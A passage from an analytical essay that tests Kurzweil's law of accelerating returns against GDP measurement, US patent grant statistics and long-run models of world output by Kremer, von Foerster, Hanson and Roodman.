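An advocate of Kurzweil's law could argue that statistics miss more gains than they used to because technology increasingly improves things that are hard to price. There is some evidence of a long-term shift in spending toward fast-changing products, which gives statisticians more improvements to miss. The New York Times' *How Well Can Economists Measure Variety?* (2001) describes a study in which Bils and Klenow divided products into "dynamic" ones, which changed often, and "static" ones, which hardly changed. Between 1959 and 1999, relative spending on dynamic products rose by 68% after correcting for income growth, and 70% of the shift came after 1979.

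The advocate could add that nobody has valued all the new products. The published GDP-B figures cover Facebook and smartphones, but a full count would also include search engines, maps, online video and much else. Byrne and colleagues accept that market productivity may have become a less reliable guide to well-being if innovation now improves leisure faster than paid work.

This is a reasonable case that life has improved faster than GDP suggests, but a much weaker case for acceleration. The study of variety ends in 1999, before the slowdown that Kurzweil needs to explain. A full count would also have to include the surplus from earlier inventions, such as television, washing machines and antibiotics, and these may have been worth more than social media.

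The known measurement errors are also too small to explain the gap. For Kling's projection of productivity growth to be correct, official figures would have to understate growth by more than 5 percentage points a year in the decade to 2015 and 12 in the next. The measured benefits of Facebook and smartphones add up to less than one percentage point a year.

Value outside GDP can't count toward a forecast of GDP, such as Kurzweil's in 2001. It also can't pay for pensions and health care, because governments can't tax the enjoyment people get from a free app. An advocate can still argue that technology is accelerating and that the economic statistics fail to show it, but must then give up the GDP and productivity charts as evidence for the law of accelerating returns and use other measures of technological progress.

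## Patent grants as a count of invention

Advocates of Kurzweil's law can use patent counts as a record of technology that doesn't depend on price indices or one person's list of milestones. On page 106 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plots the number of US utility patents granted each year on a log scale. If people use each generation of technology to invent the next, inventions should multiply exponentially, and he offers the rising line as a sign that they do.

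A patent lets its owner stop others from making or using an invention for a limited number of years, in return for publishing how it works. The economist Zvi Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, wrote that the standard of novelty and usefulness is not very high, and probably much like that for publishing an article in a scientific journal. In the 1970s, about two in three American applications succeeded.

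### Grants since 1790

Kurzweil took his figures from a table that the Patent Office updates regularly. The figures below up to 2007 come from a later edition, the USPTO's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008). The 2019 figure is from PatentWorld, a website that analyses patent data, and the 2025 figure is from Crouch's *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (2025).

| Period | Grants in first year | Grants in last year | Growth per year |
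|---|---|---|---|
| 1790–1800 | 3 | 41 | 29.9% |
| 1800–1835 | 41 | 752 | 8.7% |
| 1835–1850 | 752 | 884 | 1.1% |
| 1850–1870 | 884 | 12,157 | 14.0% |
| 1870–1916 | 12,157 | 43,892 | 2.8% |
| 1916–1960 | 43,892 | 47,169 | 0.2% |
| 1960–1985 | 47,169 | 71,661 | 1.7% |
| 1985–2000 | 71,661 | 157,494 | 5.4% |
| 2000–2007 | 157,494 | 157,283 | 0.0% |
| 2007–2019 | 157,283 | 355,923 | 7.0% |
| 2019–2025 | 355,923 | about 325,800 | −1.5% |

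On a log plot of patent grants, most of the steep rise comes before 1870. The line then rises gently until the First World War and stays almost flat for more than forty years. The Patent Office granted fewer patents in 1979 (48,854) than in 1932 (53,458). From 1929 to 2025, grants grew by 2.1% a year, compared with 3.2% for real GDP.

Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, so his chart ends soon after the rapid growth of 1985–2000, which bent the line upward and seemed to show acceleration. If grants had kept growing at that period's rate of 5.4% a year, they would have reached about 585,000 in 2025. They grew by an average of 3.0% a year after 2000, which is still faster than in most earlier periods since 1870, and patent growth has held up much better than productivity growth.

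Annual patent grants peaked in 2019 or 2020, depending on how they are counted. Rantanen (2021) counted 356,640 for 2020, including patents the office later withdrew. In 2025, grants were about 8% below their 2019 level.

### How the Patent Office moves the count

Until 1836, the US Patent Office registered patents without checking whether the invention was new. It issued 599 in the first half of that year, but only 103 in the second half, after a law requiring examination took effect on July 4. The drop reflects the change in the law rather than a fall in invention.

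The same table shows how much the approval rate can affect the number of grants. Between 1853 and 1860, applications rose less than threefold, from 2,673 to 7,653, but grants rose more than fivefold, from 846 to 4,363. Grants equalled 32% of applications in 1853 and 57% in 1860. This was the fastest period of growth after the early decades, and part of that growth came from examiners approving a larger share of applications.

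Griliches studied a fall in grants during the 1970s that many people took as a sign of technological decline. He estimated how many patents the office would have granted if it had always worked at the same speed and approved 65% of applications:

predicted grants = 0.65 × (0.10·A₁ + 0.61·A₂ + 0.25·A₃ + 0.04·A₄)

A₁ is the number of applications one year earlier, A₂ the number two years earlier, and so on. With the Patent Office's figures, the formula gives about 63,300 grants for 1971 and 65,800 for 1979, but the actual number fell by 38%, from 78,317 to 48,854. Griliches called the apparent decline "nothing more than a bureaucratic mirage". A campaign to clear old applications had raised the number of grants at the start of the decade, and the office's resources then shrank. In 1979 it had no budget for printing patents that examiners had already approved.

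He also found that from 1925 to 1987, grants varied roughly in proportion to the number of examiners over the previous three years. New applications affected grants too, but largely because the office hired more examiners when applications piled up.

The count moved in the same way in the twenty-first century. Between 2004 and 2007, applications rose by 28% and grants fell by 4%. National Law Review's *Millions of U.S. Patents, Follow-Up Re* gives 542,815 applications and 253,155 grants for 2012, up 19% and 61% from 2007. On his blog Patently-O, law professor Dennis Crouch matched these swings to the terms of the patent office's directors. Grants stagnated under Jon Dudas and rose sharply under David Kappos, who took over in 2009. According to Crouch, the backlog was so large throughout that the office could have doubled its output at any time and still had thousands of applications waiting.

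The fall in grants after 2020 also seems to have started inside the patent office. Rantanen found that filings had barely declined by mid-2021, but examiners had approved about 249,000 applications in the first nine months of the financial year, compared with 278,000 a year earlier.

The calendar also has a small effect on the count. The patent office issues patents on Tuesdays, and *Patent Grants for 2024* (Patently-O, 2024) points out that 2024 had 53 Tuesdays, which added about 2% to the year's total. The totals for 2024 and 2025 were almost equal, so the number of patents per issue day rose by about 2% in 2025.

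Courts change the number of patents by changing what inventors can protect. In 2014 the Supreme Court's decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank* made many software patents harder to get. *2019 Trends & Insights*, from the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, attributes the 2019 jump in grants partly to clearer guidance on applying that decision.

Griliches reports that foreign inventors' share of US patent grants also rose, from 19% in the early 1960s to 48% in 1988. In 2025, Japanese, Chinese and South Korean companies alone received about 100,000 US patents, 31% of the total, according to figures in Quartz's *U.S. patent grants were down in 2025 after a record 2024*.

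Foreign patents belong in a test of Kurzweil's law because the law isn't limited to one country. Griliches similarly notes, in discussing productivity, that American companies can use a new technology wherever it comes from. But a company that has invented in Osaka for decades adds to the US series only when it starts selling in America and files there. Some of the growth in grants therefore reflects trade rather than faster invention.

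### The surge after the mid-1980s

The growth of patenting between 1985 and 2000 fits Kurzweil's thesis better than the rest of the record does, because applications also surged, so examiners alone can't explain it. American inventors filed between 40,000 and 80,000 applications a year from 1900 to 1980, according to NBER's *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution* (1998), a summary of research by the economists Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner. By 1995 they were filing about 120,000 a year.

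The usual explanation was stronger legal protection for patents. In 1982 Congress created the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit to hear patent appeals nationwide, and the court soon had a reputation for siding with patent owners. Stronger patents are worth more, so companies should apply for more of them.

Kortum and Lerner (1997), in *Stronger Protection or Technological Revolution*, tested this by comparing countries. If American patents had become more valuable, inventors everywhere should have shifted their applications towards the United States. They hadn't, but American inventors were applying for more patents both at home and abroad, where the new court had no power.

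Kortum and Lerner concluded that patenting had increased because companies had become better at managing research. Companies had moved towards applied work, which leads to more patentable results, and had used information technology to speed up research. Kortum and Lerner also considered whether large companies had lobbied for changes in the law and then exploited them, but small and large firms contributed about equally to the increase, and the share of new and infrequent applicants rose. A boom in one or two fields, such as biotechnology or software, didn't explain the increase either, because patenting had grown across a wide range of technologies.

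This is good evidence for Kurzweil, since the feedback he describes is that better computers help people invent faster. However, Kortum and Lerner reached their explanation mainly by ruling out others, and they had no direct measure of how well companies managed research. A move from basic to applied research would also raise the number of patents without necessarily raising the number of important inventions, and a company can make that move only once.

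Other economists attribute more of the increase to strategic patenting. A review by Nancy Gallini describes researchers who accept that the legal reforms encouraged patenting but think much of the increase may have been wasteful. In semiconductors, where one chip can use hundreds of patented ideas, companies accumulated large numbers of patents to bargain with rivals and defend themselves in court. In *Exploring the Patent Explosion*, Bronwyn Hall found that patenting had grown in all technologies but that the companies responsible were concentrated in electronics, computing and instruments. Her finding helps reconcile the strategic explanation with the broad increase that Kortum and Lerner found, because electronics companies patent in many technical fields.

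The strategic explanation is harder to reconcile with the rise in American patenting abroad, unless companies that had already paid to prepare an application at home could cheaply file the same one elsewhere. Strategic patenting and faster invention probably both contributed to the surge, but nobody has shown what share came from faster invention, which is the part that would support Kurzweil's argument.

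### Why more patents should have meant faster growth

A steady number of inventions each year may be enough for exponential growth in productivity. Griliches explains that one invention can benefit any number of people, so it can have the same percentage effect on a large economy as on a small one. Suppose each of the *N* inventions in a year raises productivity by a fraction *a*. Then

productivity growth rate = a · N

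If *N* stays the same, productivity grows exponentially. If *N* grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, and productivity follows a double exponential. The long flat stretch in patenting between 1916 and 1960 is therefore not evidence that technology stopped improving. But Griliches adds that as economies become more complex, a typical invention affects a smaller part of them, so the number of inventions probably has to rise somewhat to keep growth steady, though more slowly than the economy.

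Under the formula, Kurzweil's patent chart is hard to reconcile with his productivity charts. Grants were five times higher in 2019 than in 1985, so if *a* had stayed the same, productivity growth from patented inventions would also have been five times higher. Griliches attributes at most a quarter of growth in total factor productivity to patented inventions. If the share were a quarter of the 1.5 to 2% a year he takes as typical, they would contribute about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, and a fivefold increase should have added at least 1.5 points to annual growth. But productivity growth was slower after 2005 than in the previous decade.

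In the 2005 discussion on Econlib, Barkley Rosser wrote that patents had been accelerating for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth. Either the average patent now covers a smaller advance, or an advance of a given size now raises productivity less, and patent counts can't show which.

Before the surge, economists were instead puzzled that patent applications had not kept pace with research spending. Applications by Americans grew about as fast as the economy until the early twentieth century, peaked in the late 1920s and then stayed roughly flat after the Second World War. Between 1954 and 1987, however, company spending on research grew by about 5% a year after inflation, and spending on basic research at universities grew by 8%. Griliches asked whether invention had stalled or people were applying for fewer patents per invention.

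Griliches thought the patent count had probably come to capture a smaller share of invention. The economist Jacob Schmookler had suggested that courts became hostile to patents in the late 1930s, that long delays made patents less useful, and that companies increasingly relied on secrecy or on being first to market. Griliches pointed to rising wages, which made the time engineers and lawyers spent on applications more expensive. People would then stop applying for the least valuable patents. Most patents are worth very little, and a small number account for most of the total value, so the count could fall a long way with little loss of useful invention.

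If the relationship between patents and inventions could change that much before 1985, it could also have changed in the other direction afterwards. *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) still described the limitations of patent data as a core issue thirty years after Griliches.

### Huebner's peak in innovation

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used patents and a list of innovations to argue against exponential progress. He defined the rate of innovation as the number of important technological developments per year divided by world population. He reasoned that this rate should keep rising if technology builds on itself without limit, but should rise, peak and fall if technology has a limit.

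For his events, Huebner used a history of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, which lists 7,198 since the end of the Dark Ages, which he dates to the middle of the fifteenth century. He then fitted a bell curve, adjusted for the growth of population:

r = 15.11 · P^0.3078 · exp(−0.00001732 · [P^0.3078 · (t − 1832)]²)

Here *r* is the number of events per year per billion people, *P* is world population in billions and *t* is the year. The curve peaks in 1873 and falls in 2024 below three events per year per billion people, the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

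Huebner also estimated how much technology was left to develop. He multiplied the rate by population to get the number of events per year and added these up over all time, including the future. By his estimate, humanity had reached 85% of its technological limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. This method always produces a limit, because the area under a bell curve is finite. The data help determine where the limit lies, but they can't show that innovation will follow the rest of the curve.

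Huebner's patent series does not rely on a subjective list. He divided the number of patents granted to US residents by the US population and found a peak in 1916. According to Reason's *Creative Accounting*, the rate had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of its peak by 1999. Huebner acknowledged the recovery but thought the series still looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

Huebner found a decline in the number of important developments per person. The fitted curve gives about 16 a year per billion people in 1873, when the world had around 1.3 billion people, or just over 20 developments that year. In *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005), a New Scientist article about the dispute, Huebner put the current rate at seven per billion. With 6.5 billion people, that is about 45 a year. The yearly number of important developments had therefore roughly doubled, although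 the rate per person had more than halved.

The rate per person gives some indication of how hard it is to innovate, but the pace of technological change depends on the total, because everyone can use an invention once it exists. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) describes the argument as one about the share of the world's population that produces innovations. That share can fall even as the number of innovators rises, especially when population grows fastest in poor countries with few laboratories.

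Huebner anticipated the objection and replied that other denominators, such as GDP per person, would make the decline steeper. World GDP per person grew 9.6-fold during the twentieth century, while population grew only 3.8-fold. His reply is correct, but it doesn't give a reason to divide at all.

Kurzweil told Adler that Huebner's list of events was "arbitrary" and couldn't be used to measure innovation. The criticism is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to Kurzweil's own milestone charts, which use far fewer events. Both men relied on what historians had chosen to record, and they reached opposite conclusions.

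Some evidence suggests that Huebner's numbers don't just reflect the tastes of two historians. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) compared them with three other indices and found a correlation of 0.865 with one from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Historians may still share a bias, such as waiting decades before they recognise an invention as important, which would make recent years look less inventive than they were. Huebner thought the bias favoured recent years. His source lists 37 separate space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which added little to the technology of the first.

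John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, argued that historians miss recent progress because so much of it happens inside existing products. A Toyota Prius contains very different technology from a Model T Ford, but a list of major inventions may include only "the car". Huebner answered that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology don't notice it. But thousands of improvements that no historian would list separately can add up to a large change, as they did in computer chips.

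The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested avoiding this problem by tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing. He added that some of these had followed exponential trends and others had not.

Smart also objected that Huebner's chart of patents per person stopped too early. Its last point was an average for the 1990s, and Smart found that newer data put the rate back at 95% of its peak. The Patent Office's table supports him if design and plant patents are included. On that basis, US residents received about 345 patents per million people in 2001, compared with an average of about 360 in the 1910s. The 2001 rate was only about 84% of the rate in 1916, the best single year.

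The rate later passed its old peak by any of these measures. In 2019 US residents received nearly half of all utility grants, when less than 40% would have been enough to beat their 1916 rate. The decline in Huebner's bell-shaped patent curve was therefore temporary. But the recovery doesn't prove that Americans became more inventive, since much of it came while grants were growing much faster than applications.

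A later series in *Inventive processes in nature* also measures innovations per billion people, and shows how much such charts can depend on one assumption. Its first seven points come from a timeline of historic inventions. The last two come from patent applications, on the assumption that 2% of them lead to real use. If the true figure were 4%, both points would double.

### Weighing patents by importance

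Counting every patent equally gives a toothpaste cap the same weight as the transistor. Economists have tried to correct for this by counting citations. A patent lists earlier patents that it builds on, so one that many later patents cite was probably influential. Griliches describes Manuel Trajtenberg's study of CT scanners, which make X-ray images of slices through the body. Patent counts weighted by citations tracked the benefits to users of better scanners, while unweighted counts were more closely related to companies' research spending. Simple counts like Kurzweil's may therefore measure research effort better than its results.

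Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues used the text of patents instead, which let them go back to 1840, long before patents routinely listed citations. They looked for patents with wording unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones:

importance = similarity to later patents / similarity to earlier patents

A patent scores high if it introduces new terms that others then adopt, and low if it repeats familiar language or uses strange language that nobody adopts. Pictet, a Swiss financial group that built on this method, hoped it would overcome some of the limitations of counting patents or citations.

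Kelly and colleagues treated the highest-scoring patents as breakthroughs and counted them over time. They found waves of breakthroughs in the late nineteenth century, in the 1920s and 1930s, and from the 1980s. The resulting indices also predict productivity for the whole economy, for industries and for individual firms. This makes them better evidence about technology than the raw count, which was flat during the second wave. But they don't support a smooth exponential. They also end in 2010 and can't settle what has happened recently, because a patent's influence becomes visible only after others have had time to build on it.

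Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk came to a more pessimistic conclusion in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). They studied 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million US patents with a measure called the CD index. It rests on the idea that a disruptive invention makes people stop citing the work that came before it. For each patent, the index looks at later patents and calculates

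CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where *F* is the number that cite the patent but none of the earlier work it cites, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the earlier work. The result runs from −1 to 1. If six later patents cite only the new invention, two cite both and two cite only its predecessors, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

Between 1980 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score for patents fell by 79% to 92%, depending on the field. The number of highly disruptive patents stayed fairly stable, so the average fell largely because the patent office granted many more patents of other kinds. This would weaken Kurzweil's case, because the growing total on his chart would consist mostly of patents that extend existing technology.

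Other researchers soon argued that gaps in the data had produced much of the decline. If a patent has no recorded references, no later patent can be counted as citing its predecessors, so *B* and *R* are both zero and a single citation gives it the highest possible score of 1. Holst and colleagues (2024) found many such cases among older papers and patents, often because their references were missing from the database, and attributed the decline to these cases.

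Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder (2024) found that the patent data Park and colleagues used started in 1976 and left out references to earlier patents. A patent from 1980 mostly cites work from before 1976, so it seems to have few predecessors and looks disruptive, while a patent from 2010 has nearly all its references in the data. When Macher and colleagues restored the missing references, much of the decline in disruptiveness disappeared.

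Park and colleagues replied that they still found a decline in disruptiveness after excluding works without references and adjusting for changes in citation practice. The critics have shown that the original figures exaggerate the decline for patents. Whether a smaller decline remains depends on how researchers adjust for longer reference lists and better records. Neither side has found the acceleration that Kurzweil's law predicts.

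### Patents in the age of AI

US patent applications fell by 9% in 2025, after seven years of growth to a record in 2024, according to Digital Science's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026). The total, which IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* puts at 393,344, was the lowest since 2019. Half of the ten fastest-growing technologies involved batteries. So far, the American figures don't show the flood of filings that might be expected if AI were already speeding up invention or just making applications easier to write.

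These numbers are weak evidence about AI because they lag behind events. Applications enter the data when the Patent Office publishes them, normally 18 months after filing, so the 2025 total mostly reflects applications from 2023 and 2024. Grants take even longer than publication.

The law may also keep some AI inventions out of the series. In 2022 the Federal Circuit ruled that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law, so a company can't patent something that an AI system invented without a significant human contribution, however valuable it is. But people who use AI to draft applications could add thousands of minor patents to the count. Analysts would need to examine a future rise or fall in grants as closely as those of the 1970s and 1980s before treating it as a change in the pace of invention.

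## World output over thousands of years

US GDP has grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a century, so it gives little support to a law of acceleration. Estimates of world output since prehistory give much more support. In the series that David Roodman analysed for Open Philanthropy in 2020, output rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Growth averaged 0.09% a year, or one doubling about every 780 years. The latest doubling took 19 years, with growth averaging 3.7% a year.

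The growth rate has therefore risen enormously, which is acceleration in the strict sense. The early figures are poor, but no plausible error in them could make Stone Age growth as fast as today's. The disagreement is over whether the rate rose continuously or in a few jumps, and whether it will rise again.

### How DeLong estimated early output

Nobody measured world output in ancient times. The economic historian Angus Maddison had estimated GDP per person from 1820 onwards, and DeLong (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present*, extended the estimates back a million years. He multiplied estimates of world population by estimates of income per person, inferring the early incomes from population growth.

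Between 5000 BC and 1345, the world's population grew by about 0.07% a year, although people with plenty of food and land can multiply by 2.5% a year. DeLong concluded from this slow growth that most people had barely enough to keep their numbers from falling. In the version that Equitable Growth, a research centre, published in 2014, he cheerfully describes this inference as making up data "out of thin air".

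DeLong's preferred series doesn't hold income per person exactly constant. In data from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to earlier periods. If population growth rose from 0.05% to 0.25% a year, for example, his estimate of income per person would rise by $233. He calculated his output figures before 1820 from population, so any speed-up in population growth automatically produces a slightly larger speed-up in estimated output.

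Some independent evidence suggests that people stayed poor. Adult men averaged about 63 inches in height before industrialisation, compared with 69 today, and DeLong reports no consistent trend in height between the invention of agriculture and the industrial era. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before 1500 and found that better land and technology had made populations denser but not measurably richer. Some historians are unconvinced. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), written by a historian of the ancient world for Book and Sword, objects to economists' claim that income per person didn't grow at all before 1800.

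DeLong multiplied output per person by an extra factor of four since 1800 to allow for new kinds of goods. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over two centuries, which strengthens the acceleration in the series. He calls the factor somewhat arbitrary and also gives a version without it.

The population figures are uncertain too. DeLong took them from the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which relied mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for 10,000 BC to 1900, and on a 1960 article for earlier dates. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's joking admission that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the sky."

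Other datasets are a weaker check than they seem. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the period before 1500. DeLong found that most long-run population estimates were close together, apart from one that was eight times higher for 5000 BC, but he warned that their agreement didn't make them correct.

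### Kremer's model and the finite date

Kremer attributes the acceleration to larger populations having more potential inventors, whose inventions everyone can use. His model combines this with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it uses up the gains from better technology.

Let *A* be the level of technology and *p* the population. With a fixed amount of land, output is

output = A · p^α

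where α is less than one, because each extra farmer on the same land adds less food. Income per person is then A · p^(α − 1). If population always adjusts to bring income back to subsistence, a rise in *A* must lead to a rise in *p*:

growth rate of p = (growth rate of A) / (1 − α)

With α at two thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Kremer next assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people:

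growth rate of A = g · p

Substituting this into the previous equation gives

growth rate of p = c · p, where c = g / (1 − α)

Twice as many people therefore grow twice as fast. Starting from a population p₀, the solution after *t* years is

p = p₀ / (1 − c · p₀ · t)

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(c · p₀), when the population becomes infinite. Since c · p₀ is the starting growth rate, the time until then is one divided by that rate, or 100 years at 1% a year.

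Kremer tested the model on 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Population grew less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600.

The relationship is much looser than the r-squared suggests. The date at which population becomes infinite under Kremer's formula varies widely with the starting point. With his coefficient, the date is 2023 starting from the population of 1960, 2012 from that of 1800, about 1120 from that of AD 1, and about AD 37,700 from that of 10,000 BC. Population grew faster than the formula implies after the invention of agriculture and slower in the first millennium AD. The recent centuries, when both population and growth were high, largely determine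 the fit.

Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on the world series. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have been the most advanced when contact resumed around 1500. The regions' technological ranking matched their ranking by area, with Flinders Island last because its people had died out. The two rankings would match by chance once in 120 times.

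This supports the idea that population matters, though five regions are a small sample, and a larger landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate. The exact formula fits the data less well. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, Kremer needed a value of *c* about six times his estimate from the world data. Even then, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimated 0.36.

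In Kurzweil's law, better technology speeds up its own improvement, whereas in Kremer's model technology speeds up because it supports more people. Kremer also considered an alternative in which technology's growth depends only on its current level. He found that to match the population record, each doubling of technology would have to make it grow eight times as fast. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without such an increase in its growth rate. The long record of acceleration is therefore weaker evidence for Kurzweil's law than it first appears, because population growth may have caused the acceleration.

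### The equation for 13 November 2026

The hyperbola with the joke date of 13 November 2026 came from the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who published it more than thirty years before Kremer's model. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that animals mostly compete as they become more numerous, whereas people can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got

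N = 179,000,000,000 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where *N* is the population and *t* is the calendar year. The infinite date, 2026.87, had a margin of error of 5.5 years. The typical gap between the curve and the data was only 7%. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

That date has now passed. The table compares the formula's predictions with actual population, using Kremer's data up to 1990 and the UN figures in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) for later years.

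| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2025, mid-year | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |
| 2026, mid-year | 479 billion | 8.3 billion |

For three decades, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's list of follow-up articles includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Shendruk (2026) finds in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula held until the 1990s.

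But the growth rate had peaked much earlier, in 1963, whereas the formula required it to keep rising. By about 1975, it had fallen below the formula's rate of 1.9% a year. The population stayed ahead of the forecast for another two decades only because of the earlier rapid growth. Someone who checked the forecast against the population in 1987 would have thought it was doing well, although the growth rate already showed that it was failing.

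The cause was a fall in birth rates. Through most of history, people with higher incomes raised more surviving children. Above a certain income, Kremer argues, people have fewer children as they get richer, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and children's education matters more. Technical progress then raises incomes instead of population. The average woman now has 2.3 children, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of UN projections. The UN expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

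The joke had a serious purpose, as TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported at the time. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted societies to control their populations with what they called a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the average family to just above two children. Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) emphasises this part of the argument. Birth rates have since come close to that target, mostly without the taxes and laws discussed in 1960.

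The forecast is a useful warning about the other hyperbolas, including the one Korotayev fitted to milestones. The forecast's curve fitted two thousand years of data, but its narrow margin of error covered only scatter in the data and made no allowance for a change in how people behave.

### Hanson's exponential modes

The economist Robin Hanson thinks history contains a few long periods of steady exponential growth, with rapid changes between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he used DeLong's preferred output series but replaced the oldest figures with population estimates based partly on genetics. His favoured model combines three exponentials and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier period of exponential growth.

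| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

Hanson estimates how fast output would grow if another transition followed the same pattern. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years by the three earlier speed-ups gives new doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision comes from only three cases, one of which doesn't concern an economy.

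The timing of the next transition is much less certain. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the two economic transitions imply that it should have come in 1976 or 1996, and the brain mode implies 2072. A different way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In an illustration where the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, output grows by more in the following six years than in the previous two million years.

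Hanson's curves had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. But his model also has more adjustable parameters, which would improve the fit even if the growth modes weren't real.

Hanson also tested his models by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth in the twentieth century. His favoured model predicted that output would grow 22-fold, and a simpler model that added four exponentials predicted 35-fold. The actual figure in his data was 37-fold. The simpler model's result is impressive, though Hanson chose the type of model knowing how the century had gone. The 37-fold increase also includes part of DeLong's allowance for new goods. If that allowance built up evenly, output grew only about 18-fold without it.

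Recent growth doesn't fit the favoured model either. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year. In the model, industry is still taking over from farming, so world growth should be rising gradually towards that rate. Instead, output took 19 years to double after 2000, longer than the 15 years Hanson gave as the current pace.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson used that 15-year figure and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to forecast a doubling time of between a week and a month, but those numbers give between three weeks and three months. He also acknowledged that Maddison's data for 1950 to 2003 offer little support for a recent acceleration in growth. Hanson expects steady growth within a mode, so he doesn't treat this as an objection. However, his theory doesn't support claims that Kurzweil's acceleration appears in postwar data.

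### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman kept the idea of continuous acceleration but allowed for luck. Plagues, wars and inventions push growth off its path, and the effects carry forward, since a smaller economy after a plague also grows more slowly. His model for world output *y* is roughly

growth rate of y = s · y^B + random shocks

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If it is one, growth is proportional to output, like population in Kremer's model. Roodman estimated *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. Without the shocks, any value above zero produces an infinite date, and the time left is

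1 / (B × current growth rate)

He fitted the model to the data and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. In some runs output exploded thousands of years ago, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. The median explosion date was 1527. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The probability that output would never explode was effectively zero.

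With *B* at 0.55, the formula puts the explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, only if output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. Output had actually been growing at little more than half that rate. At the actual rate, the explosion would come about 50 years after 2019, near 2069, which is outside Roodman's range.

On the same trend line, output would be about 70% higher in 2026 than in 2019, which means growth of nearly 8% a year. World output fell in 2020 and has not caught up with the trend since. A few slow years can't refute a model that includes random shocks, but output began falling short of the trend well before the pandemic.

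Roodman found this weakness himself by fitting the model, for each date, to earlier data only and checking where the next figure fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the figures should have been scattered evenly between high and low. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution was therefore too abrupt for his model, and recent growth has been too slow and steady.

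He doesn't take the infinity literally. The time new inventions take to spread would be enough to keep output finite. When he added natural resources that the economy can exhaust, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He reads the result as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and could go sharply up or down. That is a reasonable lesson from the mathematics, but it is a much weaker claim than that output will explode in 2047.

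### Garfinkel's objection to the early data

Hanson and Roodman treat the ancient figures as good enough to fit a curve. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources and concluded that they mostly aren't. He found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Archaeological datasets that economists hadn't previously used showed no clear hyperbolic pattern.

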